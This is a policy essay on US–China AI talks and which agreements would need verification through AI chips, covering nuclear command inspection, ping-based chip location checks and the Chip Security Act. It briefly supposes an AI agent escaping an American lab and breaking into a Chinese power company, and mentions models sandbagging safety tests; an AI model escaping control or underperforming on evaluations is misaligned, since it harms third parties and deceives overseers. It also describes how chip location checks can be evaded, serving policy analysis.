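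A hotline can work without special hardware because, after an accident, the government making the call usually wants to be believed. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Beijing sees an intrusion and has to decide whether it is an attack. Washington calls to explain what happened and how to shut the agent out, and Chinese engineers check that account against their own network logs. The call could prevent retaliation without anyone inspecting an American data centre. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes such accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. A hotline works less well for deliberate attacks because the attacker has a strong incentive to lie. Monitored chips would not solve that problem either if the attacker could use unmonitored ones.

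An Indian Express opinion article, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, also calls incident management the most feasible form of cooperation. It then suggests common safety standards and evaluation methods, which could help the two countries agree on a threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities.

The argument for doing without chips begins to weaken with a threshold of that kind. If the threshold only triggers a phone call, each government can apply it alone. But if it required a company to suspend training, the other government would want evidence that the company had done so. Response levels like those Liu proposes would raise the same problem if any of them required a country to stop something. Hotlines also deal with accidents only after they happen, and some developers want to slow the work that causes them. The Center for American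 Progress quotes Anthropic as calling for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". An obligation to suspend training would create a need for evidence, but that evidence might not have to come from a chip.

People who favour modest steps often expect them to lead to larger ones. Sisson thinks a limited agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation, and Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". But talks can also be an end in themselves. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said that the year's summits had served Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). He was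 describing the whole relationship, not AI in particular, but if he is right, a long series of AI meetings would be little evidence that limits were getting closer.

### A tracker as a treaty instrument

Even if both governments wanted limits and needed hardware to check them, China might still reject hardware that also helped enforce US export controls. Suppose Washington had already required exported AI chips to report their location so that it could find those smuggled into China. If American negotiators then proposed using the same feature to verify a treaty, Chinese officials would see it as part of an embargo on their country. A record of how many chips China has and how heavily it uses them would help an inspector check a compute limit, but it would also show Washington where its export controls were failing.

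The embargo would also have continued after the talks began. The latest American rule on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A day later, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell it none, WGCU reported. China could reasonably question whether it should help the United States count chips that American policy is meant to keep from it.

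Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists tend to distrust agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the nineteenth century have left officials wary of deals that might lock China into second place. The dispute over possible backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip is one test of how far this distrust extends to hardware.

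But China may object to unequal checks more than to checks as such. In August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, set out terms for the AI talks. It said that all participants should jointly draw a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", and that the United States must first prove that its own AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account often signals official thinking, but its post is not a negotiating position. Still, proving that American companies are subject to the same rules would require some kind of verification, and a device that both countries designed and fitted to their own chips would come closer to meeting that demand than an American tracker would.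 Trump's reluctance to open up American technology would then be as much of an obstacle as Chinese suspicion.

Tools built for other purposes can also later help verify treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union built reconnaissance satellites to spy on each other, and in 1972 they agreed not to interfere with the satellites used to verify their first strategic arms treaties. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because each side operated its own satellites from a distance, while a chip tracker sits inside the other country's machines.

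### What would prove the doubters wrong

A published text for the "joint guardrails" would most directly refute the doubters' case if it capped training runs or total compute and provided for checks on both countries. The next obvious occasion for one is the meeting expected in Miami in December. A text that only repeated the principle of human control would not weaken their case.

The arguments against expecting demand could also be wrong about the period before any limit exists. If either government paid for a verification device and cited the talks as its reason, the talks would have created demand even if no treaty followed. A joint Chinese and American trial of such a device, on chips from both countries, would also address the worry that the hardware is a tool for enforcing an embargo. An American law to track exported chips would not address that worry or show that talks had created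 demand if Congress passed it to stop smuggling.

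## Which agreements would need checks on AI chips

The "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned after Shenzhen could mean any of several promises, from keeping humans in control of nuclear launches to halting large training runs. A signed report from a data-centre chip would be good evidence of compliance with some of these promises and almost useless for others, depending on what a party would have to do to break the promise and where that would leave a trace.

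### Who decides on a nuclear launch

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the best documented promise the US and Chinese governments have made on AI so far. American officials worked for a couple of years to obtain it, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The same sentence appeared in both governments' summaries, which *Nukes and AI* describes as a win by the standards of US–China arms control, but not as an agreement.

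The United States has promised more on its own than in the Lima sentence, which mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them, and "informing" covers the warnings and advice that reach a president. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in similar words in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

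That difference matters because AI is more likely to advise on a launch than to order one. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes three main uses for AI in nuclear command: warning of attack, targeting and support for decisions. Suppose that software analyzes satellite data, warns of incoming missiles and recommends a response, and that a president with six minutes to decide approves it. A human made the decision, so the country has probably kept the Lima promise, but it is less clear that a human informed the decision. Su and colleagues found that states have not fully specified which actions must stay under human control.

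The promise is meant to protect the kind of human judgment that Stanislav Petrov exercised in 1983. He was the officer on duty when the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported an American missile attack. Petrov correctly judged it to be a false alarm. He had some time, some other information and enough authority to reject the system's warning. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* similarly describes people checking and analysing what the warning systems told them, dealing with technical faults and making the launch decision. A government could keep an officer in Petrov's role and still defeat the purpose of the promise by ordering him to approve whatever the system recommends.

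Evidence of such a breach would be in standing orders, training, software and wiring, which are all among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The two countries also define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition covers everything from situational awareness to the direction of forces, while in China the term refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* concludes that even if every nuclear state declared its commitment to human control, there would be "no simple way to verify" it.

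Checks on data-centre chips would help little, partly because the software may need so little compute. A rule that transmits a launch order when two sensors detect missiles and headquarters fails to answer would run on almost any processor. Even a language model might use very little compute. A model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) performs roughly 20 billion operations for each word or word fragment it writes. A thousand-word assessment would take about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, which an H100 could in principle perform in a fiftieth of a second. The training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations described earlier is more than a trillion times larger.

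Even a complete record of the computation would not show whether officers were free to question a model's recommendation. Two command centres could run the same model on the same chips for the same number of hours. In one, officers argue about the recommendation, while in the other they must confirm it within 30 seconds or face a court martial. The chips would produce identical reports. Harack and colleagues make the same point about civilian AI. A search for flaws in software may be legitimate when a security firm runs it and a crime when a hacker does, although the computation is the same.

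### Inspecting the command system instead

Checking the nuclear promise would require examining the command system itself. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed ways to do this for military drones and similar machines. It did not discuss nuclear command, so applying its methods there is an inference, but the task is similar because the owner has to prove to inspectors that AI cannot control one designated function, without revealing the rest of the system.

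Mittelsteadt's method lets inspectors check that AI does not control a weapon without reading all of the machine's software, which militaries would be unlikely to allow. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to read everything, because any part they missed might contain an AI program that controlled the weapon. The method divides the machine into two kinds of area. "Verification zones" contain the functions that AI must not control, such as firing, and the owner opens them to inspection. "Quarantine zones" contain whatever the owner wants to keep secret, and inspectors assume that AI is running there. Inspectors then trace every route by which an instruction can reach the firing mechanism. They can certify the machine if every route leads back through verification zones to a human being, but not if any route starts in a quarantine zone.

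The owner can separate the zones physically, with no cable or radio link between them, or with a software gate that Mittelsteadt calls a verification checkpoint. The checkpoint accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. For example, it might let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block a command to fire. Because all communication between the zones has to pass through the checkpoint, inspectors can concentrate on one fairly short piece of code.

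In a nuclear command system, the verification zone might be the equipment that authenticates a launch order and sends it to the missiles. Inspectors would confirm that an order could enter only from a console where people supply the codes. Early-warning and targeting software would remain closed to inspectors. The inspection could show that no machine can launch on its own, which outsiders cannot establish now, but not that the people at the console were exercising judgement, because the warnings they acted on would still come from that software.

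Mittelsteadt also recommends looking for AI chips inside the designated zone as a first pass, which is less intrusive than reading code. If a weapon's firing system contains no AI chip and isn't connected to one elsewhere, AI probably does not control it. But ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly. He thought this would matter less for large drones, which need to react very fast, than for small ones. A nuclear command system that weighs a few sensor readings over several minutes could probably run AI on ordinary processors too, so finding no AI chips in it would be weak evidence that it doesn't use AI.

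An inspection is also only good for the day on which it takes place, since the owner can change the software that night. Mittelsteadt offers several remedies:

- Inspectors can compute a cryptographic hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. They keep the fingerprint, from which nobody can reconstruct the code, and compare it with a new one at the next visit. A device fitted to the system could also send them fresh fingerprints between visits.
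- The owner can give inspectors a scrambled copy of the code that still works but that nobody can easily read. When Mittelsteadt wrote, the best scrambling took about a day to undo.
- A sensor can record the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics give off as they work, known as Van Eck radiation, and learn the system's normal pattern. An unfamiliar pattern would prompt a new inspection. In research funded by the Pentagon's research agency, a nearly identical technique detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

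The radiation sensor would be hard to use in the field, where ageing circuits and nearby radar or power lines alter the signal. A government would also be very reluctant to let a rival install one beside the launch equipment in a nuclear command centre, because spies can use the same radiation to reconstruct what a computer is doing.

Mittelsteadt does not expect any of this to stop a determined cheat. He borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted verification to expose a significant violation in time for the other side to respond. That standard is hard to meet for nuclear launch, where an automated system might cause catastrophe within minutes of its first use. Inspectors would have to find the forbidden connection before anyone used it. Mittelsteadt also warns that many existing systems would need redesigning to have separable zones, and that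 opening them up would make them easier to hack.

If the two governments decided to verify the Lima promise, they would need to equip bunkers with code-fingerprinting devices, radiation sensors and perhaps redesigned launch consoles. They would have no reason to ask for new features in the AI chips that Nvidia and Huawei sell to data centres.

### Other military action

The Shenzhen understanding would be harder to check because it covers far more activity in much vaguer terms. The two sides may also describe it differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for human control of AI from the Chinese state news agency, and the quote does not mention military action.

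"Involved" could mean different things. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but the weapon does not need permission to attack. If a commander approves an attack on a port at dawn and 500 drones then choose their own targets until dusk, a human has launched the operation, which may be all that Bessent meant. The standard in current Pentagon policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Su and colleagues note that constant human control of a weapon from launch to impact is nearly impossible in practice.

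Some parts of the promise could be more definite. A 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, summarised by Su and colleagues, lists abilities that operators should have, such as limiting a weapon's targets, area and duration of use, and switching it off. An inspector could test for an off switch, but it is much harder to test whether commanders defer to the AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

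Evidence of a breach would come from mission orders, radio traffic, the weapons' logs and sometimes wreckage. Harack and colleagues considered several ways to obtain evidence. A state could reveal enough of a weapon's design to prove that its AI cannot fire, but almost any design detail might help an enemy defeat the weapon. The proof might also be incomplete, because an automated system elsewhere could send the firing command by radio. A state could show that it had loaded an approved model, but it might update the software afterwards.

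Their least speculative proposal relies on delayed disclosure. Each weapon would record what it did and produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of the record without revealing them. The state could disclose the record after the fighting, perhaps years later, and the string would expose any alteration. Someone would still have to judge whether the recorded conduct was lawful. Nobody knows how to turn the laws of war into tests that a computer could apply reliably, and human assessors would learn military secrets from the records.

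Harack and colleagues therefore rate the verifiability of rules on AI in weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. Data centres are easier to check partly because they stay in one place and inspectors can watch what enters and leaves, but mainly because of secrecy. An automated check could examine a data centre's encrypted records and disclose only whether the operator had complied. But a weapon's usefulness in war depends on details that the enemy doesn't know, and most ways of inspecting it would expose some of them.

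Trump and Xi have made the most progress on human control of military force, which is the subject where researchers see the least prospect of verification. This weakens the case that the existing diplomacy will create demand for verification chips.

### Warnings and tests

A government would break a promise to report AI incidents if it knew of a qualifying incident and reported it too late or not at all. To prove that, the other side would need to know what had happened and when officials learned of it. Most of the evidence would be in company logs and internal messages. Harack and colleagues point out that a recipient can often test whether information is authentic but may be unable to establish that it is complete. As precedents, they cite states' inconsistent reporting of health emergencies under the World Health Organization's rules and the Soviet Union's attempt to conceal the meltdown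 at Chernobyl.

The Soviet Union failed to conceal the Chernobyl accident because fallout crossed borders and instruments in Sweden detected it. Some AI incidents would also be detected abroad, through the victims' own network logs. An incident contained within a laboratory might leave no trace abroad, and a chip's usual report would not help, since it would show only that a particular model had been running, not what the model did to other networks. Records that the operator could not secretly alter would help investigators afterwards, but ordinary computers could keep them.

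Under a more ambitious agreement, monitoring systems would look for dangerous computations and automatically alert both governments. This would create demand for verification hardware in data centres. Harack and colleagues think such a system is unworkable today and rate its feasibility after five years of effort as only a "maybe". If the system could also shut computers down, an adversary might use it as a weapon.

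Chips would be more useful for checking tests before release. Suppose both countries required developers to test every advanced model for its ability to assist cyberattacks. A developer could break the rule by skipping the test, cheating on it, or releasing a different model from the one it tested. Chips could help expose the third kind of breach. Inspectors would take a fingerprint of the model that passed and check that it matched the fingerprint that chips in the company's data centres reported for the model customers were using.

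Even if they matched perfectly, the test could still be worthless. Some models may perform below their real ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can train a model to give reassuring answers. Governments would therefore want to keep some tests secret, while developers would want to keep their models secret. The jointly built data centre in Harack and colleagues' scheme could run the tests without showing either side the other's material. This would require trustworthy hardware in a few special facilities, but not necessarily in every AI chip. The exchange of best practices that Bessent described would not require such hardware, because a government cannot violate an exchange of views about testing.

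### Limits on training

A party would break a compute limit by running too much computation on AI chips, so reports from the chips would be the most direct evidence of a breach. These reports would cover only the chips that the party had declared.

Negotiators would have to define a breach of a limit on training compute carefully. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could train a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the spring, then use the result as the starting point for another run of the same size in the autumn. Each run would be within the limit, but the finished model would have used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A sensible agreement would count the total behind each model, so a chip's record would have to show what each run started from as well as how long it lasted. Harack and colleagues propose that a developer who claims to be training a new model should show that its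 starting values came from an agreed source of random numbers, and not from an earlier model.

A halt to large training runs sounds simpler to check because inspectors would not have to add up operations. Whether it would require checks on the chips themselves, and how many, depends on what companies could still do. If they had to switch off their AI data centres, power meters would be enough, since a data centre that draws almost no electricity is not training anything. But a government is unlikely to give up every AI service its economy uses. If companies had to stop training but could keep serving customers, the same chips would keep running in the same buildings, perhaps close to full power. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from serving customers, and a report of each chip's workload could help them do so where an electricity meter could not.

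The halt with the smaller economic cost therefore creates more demand for verification hardware. It also leaves a loophole, because modifying a finished model can take very little computing power. Existing models could keep improving even if inspectors proved that nobody had started a large training run. Harack and colleagues consider such modifications nearly impossible to govern fully once copies of the model have spread.

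### Whether weak promises lead to stronger ones

People who favour modest declarations can accept all this and still expect such declarations to create demand for verification later. Officials who negotiate a single sentence about nuclear weapons get to know each other and learn what the other side means by its terms. Su and colleagues recommend starting with concrete, easily achievable goals, such as a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, to signal continued interest. They also point to Cold War measures such as the 1963 Moscow–Washington hotline and the 1972 agreement to prevent incidents at sea.

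In each of these precedents, the modest measure and the more demanding one look like products of the same political will, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that small steps cause larger ones. The hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty came within weeks of each other in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a strong motive for each. Washington and Moscow signed the incidents-at-sea agreement on 25 May 1972, one day before their first strategic arms treaties, which they had been negotiating since 1969.

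In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin jointly reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first issued that declaration in 1985, and two years later signed a missile treaty with on-site inspections. Five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The wording was much the same each time, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

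By July 2026, 20 months after Lima, the promise of human control had gained adherents but was no easier to check. China called for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control in a November 2025 white paper, and India said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would stay in human hands. Shenzhen extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons, and Bessent reported a "very robust discussion" there of containing the growth of nuclear arsenals. But the Arms Control Association's July 2026 review found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

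A declaration can also take the place of something stronger. Su and colleagues quote experts who regard such commitments, without measurable benchmarks, as "little more than an illusion of safety". The two countries could avoid this by following the declaration with technical work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control, along with talks among engineers on automated "firebreaks". Such talks would give them practice in discussing sensitive systems without revealing secrets, a skill that negotiators of a compute limit would also need.

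The benefit might not carry over very far, because experts on nuclear command are mostly military officers and weapons engineers, while a compute limit would depend on chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers. Talks about incidents and model testing seem more likely to lead to checks on chips, because they would bring together people who run data centres and require them to agree on what counts as a dangerous model. The Straits Times reported that Bessent told CNBC the military understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition in AI. A compute limit would directly restrict that competition, so a government's willingness to make the military promise is poor evidence that it would accept the limit.

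The table sets out where each commitment would leave evidence.

| Commitment | What would break it | Where the evidence would be | What a data-centre chip's report would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | A machine orders a launch, or people cannot refuse its advice | Launch equipment, orders and training | Almost nothing |
| Human involvement in major military action | Forces start a major operation without a human decision | Mission orders, weapon logs, wreckage | Almost nothing |
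| Incident notification | A government hides or delays news of a serious incident | Company logs, officials' messages, victims' networks | Little; it might show which model was running |
| Testing before release | A developer skips or rigs a test, or releases a different model | Test records and the model in use | Whether the model in use is the one tested |
| Compute limit on training runs | Training a model takes more operations than the ceiling allows | AI data centres, including undeclared ones | Direct evidence, for declared chips only |
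| Halt to large training runs | A developer starts or continues a large run | AI data centres, including undeclared ones | Whether declared chips are training or serving customers |

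## What a location check can prove about a compute limit

Chip reports would be direct evidence of compliance with a compute limit if they recorded how much the chips had computed. But the report that the US Congress is closest to requiring would record only a chip's location. How much that would help an inspector enforce a limit, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, depends on how the location check works and which chips it covers.

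### Timing the reply

The leading method is ping-based location verification. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, and it needs trusted servers at known places, which engineers call landmarks. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip.
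4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip's key could be, given the delay.

The signal has to travel out and back, so if the round trip takes a time t and light travels at speed c, the distance d obeys

d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 2 milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the key that signed the reply is within 300 km of the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so any valid reply within 13 milliseconds would show that the key is not on the mainland.

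This gives only a maximum distance. A 300 km circle around Singapore includes southern Malaysia and part of Indonesia, so the server could not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one in Johor, just across the strait. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the key must lie where all the circles overlap. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats this imprecision as an advantage, because an owner can show that a chip is outside China without revealing exactly where it is or how it is used.

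Delay can only make a chip seem farther away. A congested network lengthens the round trip, and so does a chip that is slow to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum distance. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says that if a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia replies fast enough, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply proves much less. If a chip took 40 milliseconds to answer a query from Singapore, it could be anywhere within 6,000 km, including in Beijing or in a nearby building with a bad connection. Officials would have a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

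The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a chip there would need a landmark in or near the city and a reply time under 0.9 milliseconds. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the method's precision at about 50 miles. By the formula, that requires a reply in roughly half a millisecond, which is plausible only if a server is close by and the chip and network add very little delay.

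Most signals will travel more slowly than the formula assumes. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the speed of light in optical fibre as about 200 km per millisecond. If a verifier knew that the whole route was fibre, the 2-millisecond reply from Singapore would show that the key was within 200 km. A cautious verifier would still use the formula's higher speed, because an owner could cheat by sending part of the signal by radio.

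Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains why the bill's supporters tend not to favour it. An owner can feed a receiver false GPS signals, and real signals often can't get through a data centre's walls.

### A key can be in a different place from its chip

The ping locates a secret key, and officials infer that the chip is in the same place. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key. A smuggler who managed this could ship the chip to Shenzhen and leave the key on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would still send a prompt, valid reply to every ping.

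Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. A fleet of several hundred thousand chips, or someone trying to imitate a fingerprint, would be a much harder test.

Export officials can tolerate some risk of key extraction. If smugglers have to attack every chip in a shipment, smuggling becomes more expensive, which is part of the officials' aim. Under a treaty, the potential attacker would be a government that could keep the chips for years and assign a laboratory to them. CNAS notes that manufacturers don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

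Against ordinary owners, the timing method seems feasible with existing chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, proposed a version that needs only software. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that this version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Nvidia has since built something similar. According to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, the company's software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and would be available first on its Blackwell chips. Customers install it themselves to manage their equipment.

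In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could comply, according to an Infobae report citing MIT Technology Review.

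### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill has changed since 2025. On 28 June, Huizenga (2026) set out a detailed version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had approved the Act for the final defence package with "minimal changes".

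Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to issue its rule. AI chips that companies export, or move within or between foreign countries, would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern". Such destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that the Commerce Secretary adds.

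Despite its name, a chip security mechanism need not be in the chip. The text accepts any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them or from another body the Secretary considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through software or firmware;
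- other methods that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a barred country.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Europe might be allowed to certify its own inventory, while a little-known reseller in Southeast Asia might have to use pings. Many exported chips could therefore lack any new reporting feature even after the law takes full effect.

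Huizenga's text also may not be read as directing the Secretary to require features that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places). Nor may it be read as directing the Secretary to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the Act to chips inside the United States. The text also exempts chips not meant for AI data centres, and it exempts companies that only manufacture other firms' designs from the requirements on security mechanisms.

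The clause on kill switches does not forbid them, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes it as a prohibition. It only prevents anyone from reading this Act as an order to require them, and another item on the list preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws. Congress could also pass another law, and Infobae reported that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to confirm that they have a licence to operate.

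A more important change for a treaty is that Huizenga's version appears to have dropped the 2025 bill's explicit reference to a study of workload verification, the feature a compute limit would need most. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* criticized that study at the time. Huizenga's version orders a study of ways to stop owners tampering with chips, and of any other method the Secretary thinks would prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", which might include workload reporting.

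The research on tampering would still help treaty designers, because inspectors could not rely on reports from a chip whose owner had altered it. But the research would take time to affect products. The Secretary would have two years to complete the first assessment and up to two more to require any improvements it recommended. If the president signed the Act in December 2026, the first requirement could come as late as December 2030. Until then, the law would mostly create demand for software, audits and record-keeping.

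### How the methods compare

In a September 2026 report, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Mittelsteadt's work, compared ways of locating exported chips: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. They decided that a good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the report.

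Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. For example, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the footage.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and estimated the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This strongly supports using pings as a first check, at least within the range of assumptions the team tried. Pings could still miss most smuggled chips, and Feldgoise said the method had serious limitations. He recommended adding physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

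Physical inspection would probably be worth more under a treaty than in CSET's comparison, so a treaty inspector might rank the methods differently. The simulations measured success by the number of diverted chips found, and a diverted chip is normally one that an exporter once sold to a known buyer. An inspector checking a compute limit would also be looking for chips that had never been on anyone's list. Pings cannot find those, but a person walking through a data centre can count chips of any make, including ones that nobody has connected to a landmark.

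Pings also reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, as IAPS points out, because a chip has to be running to reply. For an exporter, this gap lasts a few weeks, but a government planning to break a compute limit could keep a large stock of chips in crates until it was ready to use them.

### Counting to 10<sup>26</sup>

A ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on any one training run is a convenient example because the Biden administration's executive order on AI used that number as a reporting threshold. Developers had to report any system trained with more operations than that, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

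An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The time a developer needs to reach the ceiling is then

time = 10<sup>26</sup> / (number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

With 10,000 chips this comes to 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it is about 29 days.

Imagine two companies with neighbouring data centres near Singapore, each with 100,000 H100s. Over 29 days, one trains a single model and reaches the ceiling, while the other answers customers' questions with a model it finished last year. A landmark server pings every chip once a day, so each company returns 2.9 million valid replies. Each reply identifies the chip and shows that its key is outside China. The chips may also report a fingerprint of their basic software, but the same software can run both kinds of work. The replies would therefore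 not show which company had reached the ceiling.

The replies do not show whether the chips were working together. Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, and two chips that are each within 300 km of a server may be in the same rack or in different countries. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat location separately from measuring a workload and from establishing how many chips a developer has connected. A chip would need additional features to report its workload or the number of connected chips.

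Location reports could still help an inspector rule out some violations. If the inspector were sure that a country had only 10,000 H100s, they could calculate that those chips would take about 116 days at full rated speed to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> limit. A run that began two months ago could not yet have broken it. But O'Gara and colleagues write that leading developers typically train with more than 100,000 H100s, which could reach the limit in under 12 days at full speed. A chip count would therefore rule out very little for the companies that matter most to a treaty.

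### Which chips, and whose

An export official wants to know whether an American chip is in China, while someone checking a compute limit needs to know how many AI chips each side has, whatever their make, and what it is using them for. The table compares what the two tasks require.

| | Export enforcement | Compute-limit treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to check | American-designed data-centre chips abroad | All makes, in both countries and anywhere else that either side uses them |
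| Evidence needed | A reply fast enough to rule out China | A complete count of chips and a record of their work |
| Meaning of a missing reply | A possible case of smuggling | A possible hidden stock, or a chip in storage |
| Errors the system can tolerate | Some smuggling, if officials still catch the large rings | Hidden chips too few to complete a forbidden run |
| Whose cooperation it needs | Exporters and foreign buyers | Both governments |

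Huawei's chips are the most obvious gap, since American export rules do not cover them. Huizenga's text refers to foreign chips "not covered by the requirements of this section", and would allow the Secretary to waive the Act partly because of them. If Huawei sold enough chips abroad, Washington might relax the tracking requirements because it thought they were hurting American sales. Under a treaty, that growth in Huawei's sales would be a reason to check more chips.

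An American location check would cover less of China's computing if China relied less on American AI chips, and its purchases are moving in that direction. Beijing discourages companies from buying American AI chips in order to support a domestic industry led by Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

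The Act also excludes chips inside the United States, which is just as serious a problem for China. A Chinese inspector would want to know about the data centres where American companies train their largest models, and the Act would collect no information from those data centres.

Location checks also can't detect when a Chinese company rents computing from data centres in Malaysia or elsewhere. The chips stay in the country the exporter sent them to, so they would pass every ping. According to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection to location checks in general, noting that a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Commerce Department's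 November rule dealt with renting separately, by capping the compute that Chinese companies can hire.

Suppose a Singaporean company owns 50,000 Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to a Chinese developer for a month. Negotiators would have to agree on a rule for whether that computing counted against China's limit, and then find a way to identify the customer. A location report would show only that the chips were in Malaysia.

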